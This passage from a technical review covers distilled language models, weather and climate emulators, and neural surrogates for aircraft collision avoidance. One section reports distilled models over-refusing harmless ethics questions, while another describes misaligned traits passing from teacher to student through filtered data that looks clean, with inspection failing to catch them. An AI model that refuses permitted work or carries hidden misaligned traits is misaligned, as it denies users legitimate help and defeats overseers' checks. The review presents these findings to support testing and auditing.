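### Doubt expressed in words

Most users judge a model's certainty from its wording. "This is probably a contract" and "This is a contract" call for different amounts of checking. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A language model rated how decisive each reasoning step sounded, and the researchers compared the ratings with an estimate of confidence based on the probabilities the distilled model assigned to possible next tokens.

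The student sounded more decisive than its teacher on SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, although the teacher was more accurate. A team that approved the teacher partly because it expressed doubt appropriately cannot assume that the student does too. The comparison used one prompt and one way of estimating confidence, so the difference may be larger or smaller in other settings.

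A single score for how well wording matches confidence can hide this change. For each step, Gani and colleagues calculate

$$F = 1 - |D - C|$$

where $D$ is how decisive the wording is and $C$ is the model's estimated confidence, both from 0 to 1. A cautious teacher with $D = 0.5$ and $C = 0.6$ scores 0.9, and so does a bold student with $D = 0.8$ and $C = 0.7$. On SuperGPQA, the teacher and student had almost the same overall score (0.769 and 0.766), even though the student was bolder. The builder should therefore compare decisiveness and confidence separately.

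On legal questions, the study compared the distilled model with Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model built from the same base, not with the teacher. The distilled model used more decisive language than Qwen3-8B but had lower estimated confidence, so its wording and confidence matched more closely. This is an improvement by the study's measure, but it doesn't mean a lawyer can rely on the model's tone. Its wording was about equally decisive on legal questions, where it was right 76% of the time, and on Humanity's Last Exam, where it was right 6% of the time.

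The medical audit found a similar weakness. Steps containing words such as "may" and "likely" were about 23 percentage points more likely to be wrong than steps without them, so these words still helped readers spot errors within an answer. But because the words were about as common after distillation as before, they gave readers no sign that the overall error rate had risen. To detect this, a builder has to compare the wording with correctness separately for the student and the teacher.

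### Stereotypes, refusals and safety

Distillation can also change behaviour that accuracy tests don't cover. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models of the same kind, using open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

| Behaviour | Chat models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers to neutrally worded prompts | 4.9% | 10.5% |
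| Refusals to answer questions about events after training ended | 24.5% | 8.2% |
| Refusals to answer ordinary ethics questions | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Leaks of personal details when the prompt included examples of refusing | 22.4% | 5.1% |

Distilled models protected personal details better, but they refused many harmless ethics questions and seldom declined questions they could not reliably answer. For example, a doctor might ask about a drug approved after the model's training ended. The model should decline to answer, but a distilled model would be more likely to guess.

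A single refusal rate would hide these opposite errors, so a builder needs one set of test questions that the model should answer and another that it should decline. Stereotyping and privacy each need a separate test.

Kini's group did not run the teachers on these prompts, so we can't tell from their results whether the stereotypes came from the teachers. If a teacher gives the same stereotyped answers, the builder can choose another teacher or filter its output. Otherwise, the fault lies in the student or the training. Models trained with reinforcement learning gave stereotyped answers more often than distilled models did, at 14.4% of the time.

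Learning from a safer teacher doesn't necessarily make a student model safer. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three students on a safer teacher's refusals. All three gave more unsafe answers after training, although the increase for one could be due to chance. Builders need to repeat the safety tests on the student, even if the distillation was meant to make it safer.

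### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student model can acquire a teacher's unwanted traits even when every sign of them has been removed from the training data. They gave a teacher a trait and had it produce data unrelated to that trait. A student trained on the data often acquired the trait.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes an experiment in which researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that didn't fit the number format and trained a student model on 10,000 examples. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher without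 the instruction had no comparable effect.

Harmful traits can spread in the same way. The researchers used a misaligned teacher, which gave hostile or harmful responses to ordinary questions, to write solutions to school mathematics problems. They discarded every solution that had a wrong answer or showed any sign of misalignment. After training on the remaining solutions, the student gave misaligned responses to neutral questions about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

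The effect depends on how closely the two models are related. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that it occurs only when teacher and student start from the same base model. The published version extends this to base models that behave very similarly. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly had the same starting weights, passed traits to each other. Smaller models in the GPT-4.1 family did not reliably exchange traits with them.

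A mathematical result helps to explain why the starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and a small change $\Delta_T$ gives the teacher its trait. The student then takes one small training step, $\Delta_S$, towards the teacher's outputs on some unrelated data. If the loss is the squared difference between their outputs, then

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S \;\propto\; \lVert J\,\Delta_T \rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

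where $J$ describes how the outputs on that data respond to small changes in the weights. The left side measures whether the two changes point in the same direction. It can't be negative, so the student either moves towards the teacher's trait or, in rare cases, doesn't move along that direction at all. If the models start with different weights, the same change may mean something different in each, and the argument no longer holds. Real training takes many steps, so the result makes transfer plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Some animal preferences did not transfer in some models.

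Later work suggests that using a different base model gives only partial protection. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the training prompts cover a wide range of subjects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also pick up traits related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the original trait. A test for a single trait could therefore miss the change.

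For medical work, the risk of a trait passing from teacher to student is greatest when a developer trains a model on output from an earlier version of itself, or uses one model as both teacher and student. The risk is probably lower in the medical audit, where a DeepSeek teacher trained a Qwen student. None of these experiments tested a medical trait, such as a preference for one drug, so it is unknown whether one would transfer.

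Inspecting the training data is a weak check, because in Cloud's experiments neither people nor a language model could reliably find the trait in the filtered data. A builder can instead record which base model each teacher came from, and train a second student on data from a teacher without the suspected trait. If the two students behave differently on a broad set of questions, the teacher is the likely cause. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify acquired traits from the changes in the student's weights. This method doesn't need the training data, so it could help a hospital or auditor that has the weights of both the student and its base model.

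## Emulating physical simulations, tested on weather and climate

A builder can query a credit model or a teacher network millions of times, but a single run of a physical simulation may take hours. The builder therefore has to fit an emulator to few runs, and needs to know how far to trust it on inputs between those simulated. Palar and colleagues distinguish simulations that solve equations, such as those for airflow over a wing, from those that follow many individuals, as in some models of epidemics. An emulator treats both as a rule that turns inputs into outputs.

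### Fitting an emulator to a few runs

The work usually has five steps:

1. Choose the inputs to vary and the range of each.
2. Spread the runs across those ranges. A common method for 20 runs divides each input's range into 20 equal slices and uses every slice exactly once.
3. Run the simulation and fit the emulator to the results.
4. Predict some runs kept out of the fit, and count how often the true output falls within the emulator's stated margin of error.
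5. Add runs where the emulator is least certain, and repeat.

Steps 4 and 5 need an emulator that estimates its own uncertainty. The standard choice is a Gaussian process, the kind of statistical predictor that Sacks, Welch and colleagues used in 1989. It assumes that similar inputs give similar outputs, and a function called the kernel, $k(x, x')$, sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs are related. For a simulation that always gives the same output for the same input, the prediction $m(x)$ and its variance $v(x)$ are

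$$m(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top} K^{-1} \mathbf{y}, \qquad v(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top} K^{-1}\, \mathbf{k}(x)$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ lists the outputs of the runs, minus their expected average. $K$ is a table of the kernel's values between every pair of runs, and $\mathbf{k}(x)$ lists its values between the new input and each run. The prediction is a weighted sum of the known outputs. The variance is its value before any runs, $k(x,x)$, minus the amount by which the runs reduce uncertainty about the output at $x$.

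Suppose a simulation has one input, and an engineer has run it at 0 and at 1, with outputs 0.4 and 1.0. A common kernel is the squared exponential,

$$k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2}$$

where the length $\ell$ sets how far the resemblance between outputs extends. With $\ell = 1$, the kernel between the two runs is 0.607. At 0.5, halfway between them, the kernel to each run is 0.882, and the variance is $1 - 2(0.882)^2/1.607$, or about 0.03.

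| Input | Prediction | Variance | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (already run) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 exactly |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.43 to 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.97 | −1.78 to 2.09 |

At 3, the variance is almost back to 1, its value before any runs. The emulator still gives a prediction there, but the engineer can see from the wide range that it shouldn't be used.

### When the warning fails

The outputs $\mathbf{y}$ don't appear in the formula for the variance. Once the engineer has fixed the kernel, the variance depends only on where the runs are, so the warning is only as good as the kernel. The same two runs give very different variances with other lengths:

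| Length $\ell$ | Variance at 0.5 | Variance at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

If the true length is 0.25 and the engineer assumes 1, the emulator reports low uncertainty at 0.5 even though it has almost no information about that point. If the engineer assumes 4, the warning at 3 largely disappears.

Engineers usually estimate the length from the runs, which works only if the simulation behaves similarly elsewhere. A wing's lift rises smoothly as the wing tilts upwards, until the wing stalls and the lift drops. If every run is below the stall angle, the estimated length will be long, and the emulator may predict high lift, with a narrow range, at an angle where the wing has stalled. Step 4 can expose a bad kernel, because about 95% of the held-out outputs should fall within their 95% ranges. In this example, it can do so only if some of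 the held-out runs are beyond the stall angle.

Gaussian processes also become slow with many runs. The work in the standard calculation grows with the cube of the number of runs, so doubling the runs multiplies the work by eight. A global weather map with a point every quarter of a degree has more than a million points, each with several variables, and there are decades of records to learn from. Weather emulators are therefore usually neural networks.

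### Neural emulators and repeated steps

Most AI weather models are trained on ERA5, a reanalysis, or reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. The AI model takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts its state some hours later. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own prediction as the next input. With six-hour steps, a ten-day forecast takes 40 predictions.

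Errors can build up along the way. Suppose each step adds a new error of size $\delta$ and multiplies the existing error by $a$. After $n$ steps the error is

$$e_n = \delta\,\frac{a^n - 1}{a - 1}$$

After 40 steps, the error is about 17 times $\delta$ if $a = 0.95$, and 443 times $\delta$ if $a = 1.1$. Two emulators could therefore perform equally well on a single-step test even if one is useless after ten days.

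Some of this error growth would occur even in a perfect model, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small errors in the measured starting state grow. To find how much the emulator adds, a tester has to start it and a physical model from the same state.

One remedy is to train the network on several steps in a row so that it learns to continue from its own output, as on-policy distillation does for language models. Another is to use different networks for different stages of the forecast. The FuXi emulator uses one network for days 0 to 5, a second for days 5 to 10 and a third for days 10 to 15.

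Both remedies can push a network towards forecasts that stay close to the average. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2026) tested six emulators on forecasts 10 to 15 days ahead. FuXi had the lowest typical error worldwide, 8% lower than that of forecasting the average for the time of year. But over most of the globe its forecasts varied 25% to 75% less than real temperatures, and they lost much of their fine detail between days 10 and 11, when FuXi switches to its third network. During six severe heat events, FuXi's typical error was 30% higher than its global figure. AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), was the best emulator in those events, but ECMWF's physical model predicted a larger share of the extreme heat than any emulator did.

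### Weak baselines

Speed is the main reason to emulate a simulation, but published claims about speed are often unreliable. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related physics. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) had compared their model with a weak version of that method.

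They set two rules for a fair comparison. First, the two methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver can also trade accuracy for speed, so comparing a rough emulator with a very precise solver exaggerates the emulator's gain. For example, coarsening a two-dimensional grid from 64 by 64 to 8 by 8 leaves 1/64 as many points and typically allows time steps eight times as long, which cuts the solver's work about 500-fold. Second, the standard solver must be an efficient one for the problem.

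McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In nine, the stronger baseline was at least 100 times faster than the original, and in seven it beat the machine-learning model. One well-known emulator had a reported speed-up of up to 1,000 times. It was still faster than the stronger baseline, but by about ten times at most, judging from these figures. The papers that made fair comparisons also tended to report smaller gains. The review excluded one popular type of neural solver because researchers already knew it was slower than standard methods.

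The case for weather emulators is stronger, because their developers usually compare them with ECMWF's forecasts, which are among the best available. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the emulator GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, on 90% of 1,380 measures. Weather emulators run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physical models, though usually on a coarser grid. HRES has a grid about 2.5 times finer than GraphCast's. A physical model would run roughly 16 times faster on the coarser grid, but the emulator would still be hundreds of times faster.

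These scores are averages over ordinary days, so they leave open how emulators perform in rare and dangerous weather.

### Storms missing from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by removing strong storms from an emulator's training data. They trained the FourCastNet model on the full ERA5 record from 1979 to 2015, and again after deleting every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5. For a control version, they deleted the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They tested all versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

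The full and control versions forecast the storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated the storms' strength. The version trained without strong storms failed. When its forecasts started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the researchers ran five separately trained networks from 51 slightly different starting states. All 255 forecasts from the version trained without strong storms had the hurricane weakening at first, and none reached Category 5 strength. A forecaster who took this agreement as a reason for confidence would have been badly misled. Testers could also have missed the problem, because this version was about as accurate as the others on global weather and weaker storms.

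The emulator did better when the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin. The version trained without strong storms in the western Pacific still forecast that storms there would intensify, and it matched the fully trained version on 3 of 13 storms. It had apparently learned from similar storms in other oceans. Training data on storms outside the tropics did not help. Those storms can have equally low pressure, but they form differently.

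Physical inconsistency alone can't explain the failure. In a real tropical cyclone, the inward pull of low pressure nearly balances the outward forces on the rotating air. Within about 200 km of the centre, neither the fully trained version nor the one trained without strong storms reproduced this balance, yet the fully trained version forecast the storms' strength fairly well.

The same distinction may explain why two emulators successfully forecast extreme rain in Dubai. In April 2024, an area around the city received 60 mm in 12 hours. The local maximum in the training data of the three emulators tested was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, while FuXi stayed below 33 mm. The training data contained similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere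 with at least as much rain. The researchers found signs that the emulators had learned from those storms, and none that they had extrapolated from weaker ones. This evidence is less direct than that from the cyclone experiment, because the researchers did not retrain GraphCast or AIFS without those storms, which would have taken too much computation.

A local record can therefore still be within the range of an emulator's training data. To judge whether an event lies within the domain of validity, a builder has to check whether the training data contain a similar event of the same strength anywhere.

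### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested emulators on actual record-breaking weather. They identified times in 2018 and 2020 when a place was hotter, colder or windier than it had been in the same calendar month of any year from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 alone they found 162,751 heat records on land, counting each grid point and time separately. The emulators GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather mostly beat the physics-based model HRES across all weather, but HRES beat all three on heat, cold and wind records at nearly every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). The emulators' errors were larger the more an event exceeded the old record.

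This result is partly due to training the emulators to minimise squared error, which rewards a network for forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 70% chance that tomorrow will reach 30°C and a 30% chance that it will reach 40°C, and the local record is 38°C. The mean is 33°C, so the network is rewarded for forecasting a temperature below the record, despite the 30% chance of breaking it.

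| Forecast | Squared error if 30°C | Squared error if 40°C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30°C | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| 33°C (the mean) | 9 | 49 | 21 |
| 40°C | 100 | 0 | 70 |

The mean gives the lowest average error, so the network learns to forecast 33°C. It will never forecast a record in this situation, although a record occurs three times in ten. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes forecast 40°C. If a test counts only the days that reached 40°C, HRES has an advantage even if both models have the same information.

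Two of Zhang and colleagues' findings suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. HRES still did better when they scored only the cases in which a model had forecast a record. The gap between the models was also widest at short lead times, when the outcome is least uncertain and the mean should be close to it. Errors also grew with the size of the record, but this is weaker evidence of a failure to extrapolate, because any forecast of the mean will look worse when the test selects the most extreme outcomes.

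Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, then compared several ways of scoring the same forecasts. The Zhang here is the lead author of the first study. They gave HRES and three emulators the same starting data for 2022 and compared them all with the same estimate of the actual weather. Their error rates imply these totals for every 100 heat records that occurred:

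| Model | Records forecast | Correct | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 152 | 53 | 99 | 47 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 11 | 73 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

HRES missed the fewest records but raised the most false alarms. It caught 26 more records than Aurora and raised 88 more false alarms. HRES is the better choice if missing a record does more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm, which is plausible for a city deciding whether to open cooling centres. An operator that shuts down a power line at every warning might prefer Aurora.

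HRES came first when Biegert and colleagues scored only the records that occurred. Aurora usually came first on a score that counted false alarms, but that score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Biegert and colleagues also measured the information in the forecasts separately from any tendency to predict too many or too few extremes. The models' forecasts contained similar amounts of information, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less.

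### Ensembles and record heat

An ensemble avoids the problem with the mean by producing many possible forecasts instead of one. In the temperature example, about 30% of a good ensemble's members would reach 40°C. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble on forecasting heat records over land in 2022 up to five days ahead.

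They also tested the physical ensemble after a standard statistical correction, which uses past forecasts to adjust the ensemble's average and spread at each place. Weather services routinely make such corrections. The last column of the table uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and what happened (1 for a record, 0 for none).

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Improvement in Brier score over the uncorrected physical ensemble, three days ahead |
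|---|---|---|
| Physical, uncorrected | 39–45% | |
| Physical, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 24% |

Even a perfect ensemble would miss some records entirely, because records are unusual outcomes, but the uncorrected physical ensemble missed far more than the others. A statistical correction removed that gap, so the uncorrected ensemble resembles the weak baselines that McGreivy and Hakim criticised. The Brier scores are better evidence for the AI ensembles, which still scored better than the physical ensemble after its correction. The correction made the physical ensemble forecast too many records, while WeatherNext 2 forecast about the right number.

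The result also depends on which data the forecasts are judged against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's estimate of the weather at each moment, which the developers of both AI models had used in training. That estimate showed 795,818 heat records in 2022, counted by place and time. ERA5 showed 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. Judged against ERA5, the AI ensembles did better on some measures and times of day and worse on others.

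Measurements from weather stations are a more independent check. At 5,778 stations, 50% to 52% of records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the uncorrected physical ensemble. The AI ensembles still did better, but by about 11 percentage points rather than 30.

The two studies can both be right, because a single forecast from an emulator trained on squared error predicts record heat poorly, while an AI ensemble can estimate the chance of record heat better than a physical ensemble. Wessel and colleagues accept that the AI models may still be limited in how far they can extrapolate. Their study shows only that any such limit did not make the AI forecasts of record heat worse than ECMWF's in that year.

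### Storms and heavy rain

Neither study answers the question for storms or rain. Wessel's group tested only temperature, and Zhang's left out rain because ERA5 represents it poorly. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 papers that compared AI and physical forecasts of extreme weather. AI models were generally better at forecasting the tracks of tropical cyclones, and physical models were better at forecasting their strength. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, three emulators matched an American physical model on the track but underestimated the winds near the surface.

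For the record rainfall in the Chinese province of Henan in July 2021, GraphCast predicted the location of the rain better than HRES did but underestimated the total, even in forecasts made as the event began.

Nearly all the tests on record-breaking events used emulators that forecast a mean. AI ensembles might do better on storms and rain, as they did on heat, but few studies have tested this, and the models' own developers ran many of those tests. Violent storms are also too rare for quick testing. Sun and colleagues had 20 Category 5 storms from six years. Even if an emulator forecast all 20 correctly, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

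Combining learned and physical models is a practical way to use their different strengths. In one study that Messori and colleagues describe, researchers used Pangu-Weather's forecast of the large-scale weather to drive a detailed physical model of one region. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, this combination gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days ahead when a physical model supplied the large-scale weather.

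### Separating inherited from created error

Climate emulators run for decades, so nobody can check them day by day against real weather. Scientists compare statistics instead, such as the number of hot days a year. If an emulator gets these wrong, the error may be either inherited or created. Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, shows how to tell the difference:

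1. Calculate the same statistic in the same way for the emulator, its parent and a record based on observations.
2. If the parent differs from the observations and the emulator differs in the same way, the emulator inherited the error. If the parent is right and the emulator is wrong, the emulator created it.
3. Compare two runs of the parent to see how large a difference can arise by chance.
4. Run an unrelated physical model with the same sea temperatures as the emulator. If it doesn't show the error, those temperatures are probably not the cause.
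5. If possible, train the same kind of emulator on a different parent. Inherited errors should change with the parent, and created ones should remain.

Zhang applied this to three versions of an emulator called ACE2. Two were trained on a physical model, SHiELD, and one on ERA5, which also served as the record of observations. The table shows two statistics for summer temperatures over land. The first is the size of the hottest 1% of departures from normal, compared with ERA5. The second is how long it takes for an unusually warm or cool spell to stop having much influence on later temperatures (a correlation below 0.1).

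| Model | Size of the hottest departures | Time for temperature memory to fade |
|---|---|---|
| SHiELD (parent) | 13% too large | 12 days |
| ACE2-SHiELD | 9% too large | 8 days or less |
| ACE2S-SHiELD+ | 10% too large | 8 days or less |
| ERA5 (parent and reference) | | 11 days |
| ACE2-ERA5 | 1.5% too large | 8 days or less |

The exaggerated heat comes mostly from the training data. It appears in both emulators trained on SHiELD and almost disappears in the one trained on ERA5. SHiELD also had 1.2 to 3.2 times as many very hot days as ERA5, depending on the temperature threshold, and ACE2-SHiELD reproduced the excess. The loss of memory comes from the emulators themselves, since memory fades faster in all three than in the data they were trained on. An unrelated physical model with the same sea temperatures showed no significant loss in summer.

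The cause is clearer in the case of rain. In the real world and in SHiELD, wet soil keeps releasing water for weeks after rain, which cools the air, while dry soil lets the air heat up. The ACE2 emulators do not track soil moisture, and they retained only 17% to 23% of the summer link between past rain and later evaporation in their parent models. NeuralGCM, an emulator with a physical core, seemed to keep its summer temperature memory but lost the memory of rain just as badly. A tester who looked only at temperature could therefore wrongly conclude that NeuralGCM represented the land properly.

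The two kinds of error need different remedies. A user of ACE2-SHiELD can subtract SHiELD's known bias from the hot-day counts, or a developer can train the emulator on a better parent model. Neither would make the emulator account for earlier rainfall, which probably requires tracking soil moisture. The current emulators are therefore a poor choice for studying how drought worsens heatwaves.

ERA5 is both the parent and the reference for ACE2-ERA5, so every difference between the emulator and ERA5 counts as an error the emulator created. The procedure therefore can't reveal errors inherited from ERA5. Finding those would require independent observations, such as measurements from weather stations.

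### Matching the record for doubtful reasons

An emulator can match its parent's record without having learned why the climate changed. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) examines eight climate emulators trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. For simulations of the past, the emulators received observed sea temperatures and sea ice but no information about carbon dioxide or ozone.

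Several emulators reproduced the warming over land about as well as physical models do, while one barely warmed and another cooled slightly. Across all emulator runs, the trend from 1981 to 2014 ranged from −0.28°C to 1.18°C, compared with 0.63°C to 1.06°C for physical models and 0.96°C in ERA5. Both ranges exclude the lowest and highest 5% of values.

Some of the successes may have happened for the wrong reasons. Most of the emulators reproduced the observed cooling of the stratosphere, but the main causes of that cooling are carbon dioxide and ozone, which the emulators were not given as inputs. They had probably learned to associate the cooling with sea temperatures, which changed over the same years. That association could fail in a future where sea temperatures and carbon dioxide change in a different combination.

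The clearest case is the emulator cBottle-1-3. Winds high above the equator switch between easterly and westerly about every 28 months. The emulator's correlation with this cycle was 0.98 during the training years but −0.1 from 2015 to 2024. The atmosphere generates the cycle by itself, without being driven by sea temperatures, so the emulator had probably memorised which winds went with which sea temperatures. In a test confined to the training years, it would have ranked as the best of the eight at reproducing the cycle.

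Baxter and colleagues also ran ACE2-ERA5, which does receive carbon dioxide levels, with those levels held constant while the seas warmed as observed. The model's land warming disappeared. Physical models in a similar experiment still produced about two thirds of their land warming, because warmer seas heat the land even if carbon dioxide stays the same. ACE2-ERA5 had matched the historical trend with land warming that depended almost entirely on carbon dioxide rather than on sea temperature. A scientist who used it to study the effect of warmer seas alone would get the wrong answer, even though its simulation of the past looked right.

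## A full case: neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Surrogates for aircraft collision avoidance are easier to check than weather emulators, which nobody can test on every possible storm. The original collision avoidance model is a finite table of numbers, so engineers can compare the surrogate with every entry and can sometimes prove how it behaves on the inputs between entries.

### The table and its replacement

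ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it takes in seven facts about an encounter with another aircraft (the intruder): the distance to it, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advisory. It then gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no action needed), a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees a second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees a second).

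The designers calculated in advance which advisories best prevent collisions without causing needless alerts. The resulting table scores each of the five advisories in 120 million situations, for a total of 600 million numbers. It takes up more than 2 GB, even after the designers thinned it 180-fold. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

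In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network with about 600,000 weights to reproduce the scores. The network needs 2.4 MB.

### A loss that protects the best advisory

Squared error, the usual loss, penalises all errors of the same size equally. This suits the table poorly because the best two advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can reverse their order. Julian's team therefore used an asymmetric loss, which penalises errors more heavily if they make the best advisory look worse or another advisory look better.

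Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give a later version as a formula. If higher scores are better and $e$ is the network's score minus the table's, the loss for one advisory is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} c\,(N-1)\,(e^2 + |e|) & \text{if it is the best advisory and } e < 0 \\ c\,(e^2 + |e|) & \text{if it is not the best and } e \ge 0 \\ e^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

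where $N$ is the number of advisories and $c$ is a constant, set to 40. The factor $N-1$ compensates for there being only one best advisory among the $N$. Suppose two networks reproduce three of the five scores exactly and are off by 0.15 on the other two:

| | Strong left | Weak left | Advisory chosen | Squared error | Asymmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 10.00 | 9.80 | Strong left | | |
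| Network A | 9.85 | 9.95 | Weak left | 0.045 | 34.5 |
| Network B | 10.15 | 9.65 | Strong left | 0.045 | 0.045 |

The two networks have the same squared error, although only network B gives the right advice. In Julian's tests, training with the asymmetric loss preserved 90% to 94% of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72% to 74% for squared error.

### Better than the table in simulation

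Julian's team ran the table and the network through 1.5 million simulated encounters. They also tested a more faithful compression of the table, which merges nearly identical parts. A near-collision means the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| | Original table | Merged table | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 2 GB | 813 MB | 2.4 MB |
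| Situations where the best advisory changed | | 0.34% | 2.07% |
| Near-collisions per million encounters | 155 | 155 | 127 |
| Encounters with an alert | 55.5% | 55.5% | 53.1% |

The network had 18% fewer near-collisions than the table it imitated, although it was the less faithful of the two surrogates. The table treats each situation like the nearest stored one, so its advice changes in jumps. The network's advice changes more smoothly, so it sometimes advised a turn a little earlier. The simulated encounters were mostly near misses, so Julian and colleagues caution that the network might not give fewer alerts in ordinary traffic.

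Although overall agreement was 97.9%, the network changed 6% to 10% of the turn advisories, which matter most when a collision is possible.

Running the large network took about 100 times as long as looking up the table. To cut the running time, developers replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Together they need less than 3 MB. Most of the later research tests these 45 prototypes, but the simulation results above come from the single large network.

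### Proving a property for every input

A simulation tests only the inputs it happens to include. Formal verification can settle a question about every input in a region at once. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced a program that does this for networks like the 45 prototypes. It works as follows:

1. The engineer chooses a region of inputs and a property that should hold there. For example, if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network should never answer "clear of conflict".
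2. The program writes the network as a set of equations and adds the opposite of the property, that "clear of conflict" gets the best score.
3. It searches for an input in the region that satisfies all of these conditions. Any such input is a counterexample. If the program shows that none exists, the property holds throughout the region.

The search is hard because each unit in the network passes on its value if that value is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If it were known which units output zero, only linear equations would remain, and those are easy to solve. But 300 units allow $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$. Reluplex starts by allowing values that violate the units' rule, corrects them one unit at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when the corrections keep failing. One proof about a single network still took 50 hours.

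Katz and colleagues tested ten properties:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores better than a set threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Failed for 35 |
| Intruder straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
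| Consistent advice in one region, such as a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left (four properties) | 1 each | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left: only "clear of conflict" or another weak left | 1 | Failed |

The last failure was a created error, because the network disagreed with the table. The developers had already seen signs of it in simulations and planned to retrain the network. The proofs also have a small gap, because Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents a full guarantee.

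### How often a property fails

A single counterexample doesn't show how common the problem is. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) estimated how often violations occur in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, for the property that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score. They report that the property fails in 34 of the 45 networks, one fewer than Katz's group found.

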